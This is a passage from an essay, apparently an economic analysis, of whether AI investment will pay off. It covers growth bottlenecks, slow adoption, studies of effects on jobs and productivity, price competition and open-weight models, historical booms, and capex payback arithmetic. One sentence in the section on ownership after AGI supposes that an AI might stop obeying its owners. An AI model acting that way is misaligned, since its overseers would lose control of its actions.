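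Spread over ten years, this gain from unlimited intelligence would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, almost doubling the roughly 2% that Americans are used to. It would eventually be worth trillions of dollars a year. The bottleneck argument is therefore a strong objection to explosive growth but only a weak objection to a large gain, and a large gain may be all an investor needs.

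Computers provide good evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. But Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, told how cheap computing would become, would have guessed that American growth would stay near 2%.

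AI could also remove the bottlenecks one after another. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can explode if AI automates all production and all research, but that otherwise the sectors that are hard to improve hold it back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth does not speed up much until the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone.

Jones and Tonetti simulated this process. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

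These dates are sensitive to the estimated rate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The fast case may also underestimate growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling far faster than machines improve in either simulation. But that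 applies only to tasks AI can already do, and the tasks it can't do limit growth.

### Adoption and the history of electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations, safety rules and laws change slowly however fast the models improve. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits only when people use it, not when a company develops it.

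Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor, so that owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new factories designed for that layout and managers who knew how to run them.

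In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan pointed out that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made people 25% more productive in those hours, it would raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.9%. These figures predate today's agents, but they show that a product can reach nearly half of adults while barely affecting output.

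Official statistics can also understate productivity gains at first and overstate them later, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a month and moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. It makes 90 units with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is a real investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. When the ten people return and the firm makes 120 units, measured productivity rises steeply, and the figures overstate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment.

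The J-curve may well apply to AI, but a believer could use it to excuse any disappointing figure. It is a good explanation only for a limited time, and only if firms are visibly spending a lot on retraining and redesign.

### What has happened to workers

The most precise study of AI's effect on workers found almost no effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbots to Danish government records of pay and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect, according to the paper's first version. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between people who had adopted chatbots and people who hadn't, and did the same for workplaces. They could rule out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

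The result also held for heavy users, people early in their careers and workplaces that had invested a lot, according to an abstract of the paper under its earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Chatbots did change people's work. Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some people who adopted chatbots moved to better-paid occupations.

This study is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly replace workers in Denmark. It is much weaker evidence about output, because it measures hours and pay, and a clerk can handle more cases without either changing. The data also end before agents could carry out long tasks alone.

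Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

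Experienced workers showed no such gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, and in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and account for rising interest rates and remote work, which makes those explanations less likely. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring also depend on how the researchers set up the calculation. A Brookings review of the research finds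 the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and calls it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

The largest estimate in this debate is that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, reached it by extending the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the gap is mostly due to people not being hired.

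This figure depends entirely on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 even without AI, there would be no missing jobs. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic's hiring boom. The decline also began five months after the launch of ChatGPT, when few businesses had reorganised anything around AI, so something else probably started it.

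If AI did cause the whole shortfall and now does all the missing workers' jobs equally well, output per worker across the roughly 160 million US jobs would be about 1% higher than otherwise. Over three years, that is roughly 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to notice in national statistics.

### What has happened to output

Output per hour is the obvious measure of AI's effect, and its growth so far has been unremarkable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

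Since late 2019, output per hour has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. So productivity growth has returned to its long-run pace after a weak period. The 0.8-point improvement is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT. Their estimate is also for total factor productivity, whereas output per hour rises whenever each worker has more equipment, even if total factor productivity doesn't.

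The latest quarter looks more dramatic, with output per hour rising at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%, as Brown reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But one quarter is a poor guide, since the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

Much of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, with investment in information-processing equipment up 37.4% and in software up 9.6%. Consumer spending, a far larger part of the economy, grew by 3.8%.

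Official statistics have no separate line for AI, so its share of growth can only be estimated. If information-processing equipment makes up about 2% of the economy, growth of 37.4% contributes about 0.75 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of the 3.4%. This estimate leaves out data-centre buildings and includes computers that have nothing to do with AI. Imports reduce the figure because statisticians subtract them. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made abroad, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and American output doesn't change. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that imports of AI chips surged in the quarter.

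Data-centre construction is not evidence for the fifth premise, whatever its exact share. A data centre adds its building cost to output even if nobody ever uses it. Growth would also slow if spending on data centres fell, but that wouldn't show that AI was useless.

The figures fit both Acemoglu's view that AI has very little effect and the possibility that it adds perhaps half a percentage point a year. They don't fit explosive growth so far, but hardly anyone expected that from models that still complete less than a fifth of freelance projects acceptably.

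### Agents that could run whole jobs

People who expect rapid change have a good reply to the comparison with electricity. AGI could plan its own introduction, whereas people had to plan new factories around electric motors. It could also fit into an existing job, using the same email and software as the person who held it before. Businesses already hand work to remote contractors within days, without redesigning anything. If an established company were slow to adopt AI, a new one could use it from the start and take the older company's customers.

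Programming gives this reply some support. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in little more than a year, without needing new buildings or laws. But programmers at an AI company are about the easiest group to switch to AI, and in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the need to review code held back output.

Whether that problem lasts depends on the AI. A manager reviews a new employee's work closely at first, then less so once the employee proves reliable. An agent that earned the same trust would need less review, but today's agents mostly haven't earned it. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco, for example, fell behind on the rent. So for now, businesses have to reorganise around AI's weaknesses, as factory owners once had to reorganise around motors.

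Even a perfectly reliable agent would face some delays in adoption. A hospital can't let software sign prescriptions until the law allows it. Insurers and courts have to settle who pays for mistakes, and some clients will insist on dealing with a person. These obstacles are serious in medicine and law and fairly minor in advertising or software, so adoption would probably be very uneven.

The reply also concerns only how fast businesses adopt AI. Even if every office in America adopted AGI in a single year, output would immediately rise by at most about a fifth under the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.3. Growth that fast would have no precedent in American peacetime history, but it would slow again until robots or reassigned workers relieved the remaining bottlenecks.

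### What the statistics would have to show

The premise is about capable AI, so weak productivity growth today can't refute it. A fair test would start once AI matches professionals on at least half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026 it did so on 15.8%. Suppose it reaches half by the end of 2028.

Output per hour should then grow clearly faster between 2029 and 2033 than the 2.3% a year of the current cycle. If businesses achieved only half of the possible gain from automating cognitive work in those five years, with σ at 0.3, growth would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, to roughly 4% a year. The premise would be wrong if the five-year average stayed below 2.5% and the industries that use AI most improved no faster than those that use it least. A five-year average smooths out most quarterly noise, and comparing industries helps separate AI's effect from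 that of a general boom or recession.

If the gains didn't come until the 2040s, the premise would have failed, because it predicts results within years. The J-curve might explain the delay, and a prediction of later gains could still prove right, as it would have for electricity in 1900. Fewer jobs for young graduates wouldn't show that the premise was right either, since a company can stop hiring without producing more.

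The prediction of explosive growth could be tested sooner. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work by 2030 and the economy was still growing by only 2% or 3% a year in 2035, bottlenecks or slow adoption would be holding growth back about as much as the sceptics expect. If AI still can't complete half of the freelance projects by then, slow growth would be evidence against the earlier premises about what AI can do.

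## Whether the firms that pay for AI will keep the profits

The sixth premise is that those who pay for AI will keep enough of the gain to justify the expense. Even if AI raises output as fast as its backers expect, the companies that built the models and data centres may not get most of the gain. Earlier technologies give reason to doubt the premise. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that between 1948 and 2001, American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as profit beyond an ordinary return on investment. Customers got most of the rest. At that rate, AI that added $3 trillion a year to the economy would bring the companies behind it a combined total of about $66 billion a year in such profit.

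### How competition passes gains to customers

A model is expensive to develop but fairly cheap to run. Suppose one costs $10 billion to develop and then uses $1 of computing power per task, and customers value each task at $10. A company with no rivals can charge almost $10 and recover its costs after a little over a billion tasks. If another company has an equally good model, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price is close to $1. Neither company then recovers its $10 billion, but both keep selling because that money is already spent and any price above $1 more than covers the computing power. Customers get almost all of the $9 difference between what a task is worth to them and what it costs to run.

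Real models differ in quality, so the maker of a better one can charge more than a rival, up to the rival's price plus what the difference in quality is worth to the customer. If the rival charges $1 for work worth $8, the maker of the better model can charge up to $3 for work worth $10. It then earns $2 a task instead of the $9 it could earn without a rival, and needs five billion tasks to recover its costs. Profit therefore depends less on how useful AI is than on how much better one company's AI is than its rivals'.

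### How quickly prices fall

Leading models are often close substitutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of ability, at about a third of the cost, according to *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Two months later GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

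The 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given benchmark score is an average, and prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology remove it. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

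The estimates all show steep falls in cost, but the rate differs a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the cost of solving problems falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

OpenAI's autumn releases show how briefly a leading model can command a premium. GPT-6 Astra launched in September at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's price per token (about three-quarters of a word), according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). About three weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra's score at less than a quarter of the cost per task. It replaced GPT-6 Sol, which had been on sale for seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial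 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce profits, because the models also get cheaper to run. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies have less to fear from free models than people think, since their own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability. This should help them keep customers. But if competition lowers prices as fast as costs fall, customers get the savings.

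AI companies can also make up for lower prices by selling more. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents, which call a model repeatedly, have tripled businesses' AI bills even though the price per token collapsed. If prices fell 13-fold over the same period, usage must have grown 39-fold.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Any company with enough chips can sell access to it, so competition pushes the price of access towards the cost of running the model. For each open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score.

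| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These delays show no steady trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind: early chatbots, then reasoning models, then agents. That time halved with each new kind. A company that invents the next kind of model can still pull ahead, but probably not for long.

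Scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index to include harder tests, with most of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, and the open model's weights weren't yet available. The best open model that people could already download was 26 points behind the best closed one. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

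Many customers don't need the best model. The technology chief of the dating app Tinder considers today's leading models good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks, according to an October report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, which cited a Financial Times article. Once an open model is as good as today's leading models, it can handle those tasks even if the leading models keep improving. Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and the company has started sending some requests to open-weight models.

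The telecoms company AT&T ran about 40% of its AI work on open models and aimed for 70% within a year. Its router, software that sends each query to a suitable cheaper model, cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that AT&T intends to stop its bills for employees' use of Anthropic and OpenAI models from growing.

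Other companies limit how much AI their employees use. Uber set a cap of $1,500 a month per employee, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. In research by the bank UBS, about 60% of companies restricted AI spending in some way, as 赵 reported in *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*. Some of these caps only prevent waste. UBS also found that companies with clear results, such as fewer calls to customer service, had little reason to cut back. AT&T's plan is worse for model makers than a cap, because AT&T can keep using more AI without paying them more.

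### Airlines and the replacement treadmill

Gary Marcus thinks AI companies will end up like airlines. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) describes a Financial Times article in which Marcus argued that the companies are all building "more or less the same product", so they fight price wars while paying for ever larger data centres. Like airlines, they depend on expensive hardware from outside suppliers. Airlines have changed how the world travels but earn very little from it. In 2025 their trade association, IATA, expected a profit of about $7 per passenger.

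AI companies are worse off than airlines in that an airline can fly the same plane for 25 years, while a model may lose its advantage in months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trail the best by a year or less. To keep an advantage, a company therefore has to keep building better models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

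Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs while no other model matches it. At that rate, the company recovers the development cost in six months. If a competitor releases an equally good model at a lower price after three months, and this cuts the profit to $100 million a month, the company needs another 15 months to recover the remaining $1.5 billion. By then most customers will have moved to newer models, and the company will have had to pay for at least one successor.

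Dario Amodei has given a more favourable example, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion the next year, while the company spends $10 billion training its successor. The company reports a large loss even though each model makes money. *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, objects that Amodei's argument assumes a gross margin of 67%, meaning that running the model uses only a third of the revenue. A richer rival such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could cut its prices and force that margin down to 30%.

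Such a cut would reduce the money left to pay for training by a larger proportion than it reduces the margin. At a 67% margin, the model in Amodei's example costs $0.66 billion to run and leaves $1.34 billion for training. If the margin falls to 30% and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $0.94 billion and leaves only $0.28 billion. Customers would have to use the model about 3.5 times as much to cover its $1 billion training cost.

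Training costs are also rising. OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027. A company could train less without losing business only if its rivals did the same or its customers stopped caring about newer models. If customers stopped caring, they would probably not pay much for older models either.

### Railways, fibre and the internet

Earlier booms produced useful networks and large losses. In the mid-1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railways. They paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments during construction. By 1847, railway building took up about 7% of national income. Construction went over budget, companies built lines into one another's territory, and shareholders had to sell other property to pay their instalments. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and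 the Great Western, one of the strongest companies, cut its dividend roughly in half.

Landowners who sold to the railways and contractors who built the lines did well because they were paid whether or not the railways made money. The public benefited most. The projects that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846 added over 6,000 miles of line, more than half the length of Britain's network today. Passengers made about 22 million journeys in 1843 and 67 million in 1850.

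American telecoms companies repeated the pattern with fibre-optic cable. They invested about $500 billion in the five years after a 1996 law opened the market, much of it borrowed. Traffic grew quickly, but each strand of fibre could carry far more than before, and several companies had laid cable along the same routes. In 2002 only a few per cent of the fibre carried any data. WorldCom's bankruptcy that year, with assets of $107 billion on its books, was the largest in America until then. Global Crossing listed assets of $22 billion when it failed, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

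Suppliers were hurt too this time. Shares in Corning, which made the glass fibre, fell from over $100 in 2000 to little more than $1 in 2002. The winners were investors who bought bankrupt networks at low prices and, later, companies such as YouTube and Netflix, which depended on cheap bandwidth.

Results were more mixed for internet companies. The Nasdaq share index, which included many of them, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. The online grocer Webvan spent about $800 million of investors' money before it closed. Amazon survived, but anyone who bought its shares at their 1999 peak waited about ten years to break even. Amazon and Google later earned very large profits, but Google did not go public until 2004. Some internet investors therefore did very well, but they were mostly not the ones who had paid for the boom.

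Google and Amazon also had advantages that the railways and telecoms companies mostly lacked. More shoppers on Amazon attracted more sellers, which attracted more shoppers, and Google used data from searches to improve later ones. Marcus doubts that language models will create such near-monopolies. So far a customer gains little from other people's use of the same model, and AT&T's router can switch models between queries.

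An AI bust might also leave the public with less useful equipment. Fibre lasts for decades, but *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, so a new company couldn't build a lasting business on a bankrupt rival's chips. Buildings, power connections and open-weight models would last longer, and people could keep using the methods researchers had discovered.

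### Why the profits might last

Cloud computing is a more encouraging comparison than airlines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out fairly similar computing power, and they too buy expensive hardware from outside suppliers. But Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of about 37% in 2024. Few companies can afford to enter the market, and moving a large business from one cloud to another takes a lot of work.

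AI companies could earn good profits for as long as computing power is scarce. Competition drives prices down to cost only if sellers can meet demand, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But the shortage may ease, since the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The profits from a shortage also go mainly to whoever owns the scarce equipment, and *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the equipment they use. UBS expected the switch to cheaper models to hurt model makers more than cloud companies, because open-weight models usually run in the cloud too.

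Some customers will also pay a lot for the best model. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol at $1.27, though it scored only slightly higher. The more expensive model can still cost less overall where mistakes are expensive. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and the cheaper one 80%, and each failure costs $100 of an engineer's time. The total cost per task is then about $20 with the more expensive model and $21 with the cheaper one. If a failure costs only $10, the totals are about $11 and $3. High prices should last longest in work such as engineering, law and medicine, where errors are costly and the models still make them.

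The argument that depends most on AGI is that a leader's advantage may grow. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model improves fastest. Even if rivals stay the same number of months behind, the lead could become more valuable, because more progress happens in each month. At 15 points a year, the rate at which Anthropic's capability index used to rise, a rival three months behind is about four points behind. At 29 points a year, it is about seven points behind. A company far enough ahead might not sell its model at all, and instead use it to design drugs or run its own businesses.

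There is little sign of this in the market yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest delays in Raschka's comparison, even though it came out after Anthropic's progress had sped up. Raschka notes that the true gap could be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Google has also caught up with leaders that seemed to have better internal models. Rivals can hire staff who know the methods, or train their own models on a leader's output.

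Companies that own chips and cloud services are more secure. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud and can pay for AI research from its advertising profits. It would probably survive a price war that bankrupted a company that sold only a model. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* predicts that the alliances between cloud companies and model makers will keep their customers even if better alternatives appear, because businesses spend months building AI into their software and sign contracts for several years. It compares this with Google's hold on search, where people could switch with one click but rarely did.

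AT&T's experience suggests that switching models is easier than this argument assumes. Switching could become harder if models learn on the job. An AI that had spent a year learning how a company works would be about as hard to replace as an experienced employee, because a cheaper model with the same test scores would have to start from the beginning. If researchers develop models that can learn this way, and customers can't take the learned knowledge to another supplier, today's easy switching will be weak evidence about profits from AGI.

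### Ownership after AGI

A company with a lasting lead keeps its profits only if governments let it. OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit arm to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI. It also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, until it reorganised in 2025. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but until the reorganisation their agreement gave it no right to use AGI, the product that was supposed to be worth the most.

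Money would still be useful if AI did most of the work, because land would still be scarce, and so would electricity and chips, at least for a while. Taxation is a more ordinary threat to profits. During the Second World War, the United States taxed profits above a normal level at up to 95%, and Britain taxed them at 100%. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares and distributed to all adult citizens. After twenty years, the original shareholders would have about 60% of their stake left (0.975²⁰).

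Governments have also taken control of whole industries. The United States ran its railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid the owners a rent based on their earlier profits. Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 and compensated the shareholders. If a government took over AI firms, it might likewise base compensation on profits from before AGI, and investors would lose the exceptional gains that had justified the investment. By June 2026 the Trump administration had already limited access to the most advanced American models, and Ma says this could drive some of Anthropic's customers to other suppliers.

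Governments can also protect profits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have removed the cheapest competition.

Some investors may want AI shares as insurance against AGI making their own work worthless. That insurance might fail when they need it, because heavy taxation is most likely if most voters have lost their wages while a few companies earn enormous profits. An investor who sees a 30% chance of losing everything in this way needs the payoff in the remaining cases to be about 43% higher (1/0.7) to make up for it. Nobody can estimate that chance well, and it also has to include the possibility that an AI stops obeying its owners.

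### Prices and margins to watch

OpenAI's gross margin, before the cost of training, was 33% in 2025, and the company hoped to raise it to between 52% and 67% within five years, according to MBI Deep Dives. The premise that model makers will keep the profits from AI would look false if gross margins at OpenAI and Anthropic were below 40% at the end of 2028 despite rapidly growing use. The evidence against it would be stronger if the maker of the best closed model also could charge no more per successfully completed task than the best open-weight model costs. Price per completed task is a better measure than price per token because a more expensive model may need fewer attempts.

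Cloud companies pay for many of the data centres, so their margins matter as well. If their operating margins on AI services stayed above 30% after the cost of replacing worn-out and outdated chips, the profits would have moved from one group of investors to another. If those margins also fell below 10%, close to an airline's in a good year, customers would keep nearly all of the gain.

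## The revenue the spending needs, and by when

A company that keeps a good share of the gains from AI can still lose money on its data centres if the gains come too late. The seventh premise is that the money arrives before the chips wear out and before lenders and shareholders stop funding new ones. AGI's arrival date matters because a chip bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by 2032, so revenue from an AGI that arrived that year would come too late to recover the chip's price.

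### The spending and who finances it

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, here mostly chips, buildings and power supply. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026. That is more than the cash their businesses bring in, which has never happened before.

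Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the whole American buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. Canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms took a smaller share of GDP during their booms. The total includes work on sites that won't open until after 2032, and companies could still cancel much of it.

Hyperscalers increasingly use outside money because their own cash no longer covers their spending. At Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, for example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Their joint venture borrowed most of the construction money and leases the site to Meta. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can leave, but it may have to compensate the owners if the site has lost value.

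Chips can be financed in a similar way, through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own assets and borrow against them. One such vehicle bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged this kind of financing and that another deal, for $36 billion, is preliminary. Much of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

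These arrangements shift risk without removing it. A hyperscaler's own debts can look modest while the financing vehicles connected to it borrow heavily against rent from a single tenant. Broadcom also supplies the chips whose financing it guarantees. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would owe the lenders money just as it lost one of its largest sources of orders.

Suppliers invest directly in their customers too. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by 2025 and in April 2026 promised up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers similarly lent their customers billions to buy equipment. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* recounts that the loans went bad when the customers failed, and that many of the sales had never reflected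 real demand. Even the full $33 billion from Amazon would cover at most a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

### What a chip has to earn

Investors use discounted cash flow to decide whether future income justifies a price today. If they can earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk, their cost of capital is 10%, and $1 now is worth as much to them as $1.10 next year. A dollar that arrives in *t* years is therefore worth 1/1.1ᵗ dollars today.

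Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years. If they earn the same amount *x* at the end of each year, the company breaks even when

100 = *x*/1.1 + *x*/1.1² + *x*/1.1³ + *x*/1.1⁴ + *x*/1.1⁵

This gives about $26 billion a year. If the income starts two years late, the first two terms disappear, and the chips have to earn about $49 billion in each of the remaining three years. These amounts are after electricity and other running costs, so revenue has to be higher. The table shows the annual income needed for other combinations.

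| Life of the chips | Income starts at once | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $63 billion | $133 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $35 billion | $49 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $29 billion | $38 billion |

The cost of capital matters much less than delay. Raising it from 10% to 15% increases the annual income needed from chips that last five years by about 13%, to $30 billion.

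The same method shows how soon AGI would have to arrive to make up for weak early revenue. Suppose the five-year chips earn only $15 billion a year until AGI makes them more valuable. If that happens after three years, they must earn about $48 billion in each of the last two years. If it happens after four, they must earn $84 billion in the last year. Investors who expect AGI to pay for the 2026 chips therefore need it by about 2029, and need customers to start paying for it almost immediately.

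### How much revenue is enough

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) applies discounted cash flow analysis to the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. It estimates that the six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in revenue from it. Over the next six years, they would need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. In the next year, they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, about three to four and a half times their AI revenue this year.

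Goldman Sachs has published lower figures. Its analyst Ryan Hammond put the break-even point for the largest American AI infrastructure companies at about $300 billion a year, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Another analyst, Eric Sheridan, considered only the $1.73 trillion that the same six companies will spend in 2026 and 2027. They would need $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return, according to 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*.

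Other estimates are far higher. Bernstein and Cummings report that Callum Williams of The Economist compared several and found that AI would have to bring in an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. The consultancy Bain puts the figure at $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*).

Most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates are all annual and it is clear which spending each one covers.

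| Estimate | Spending it covers | Revenue needed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Hammond | Hyperscalers' current investment | Break-even | $300 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, Sheridan | $1.73 trillion in 2026–27 | $1.42 trillion over three years | $473 billion |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2 trillion since 2024 | $2.4–3.8 trillion over six years | $400–630 billion |
| Bernstein and Cummings, with forecast spending | A further $5.7 trillion in 2026–30, partly overlapping | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | $1.3–1.9 trillion |
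| The Economist's comparison | Forecast spending to 2030 | – | $2.4–3.0 trillion by 2030 |
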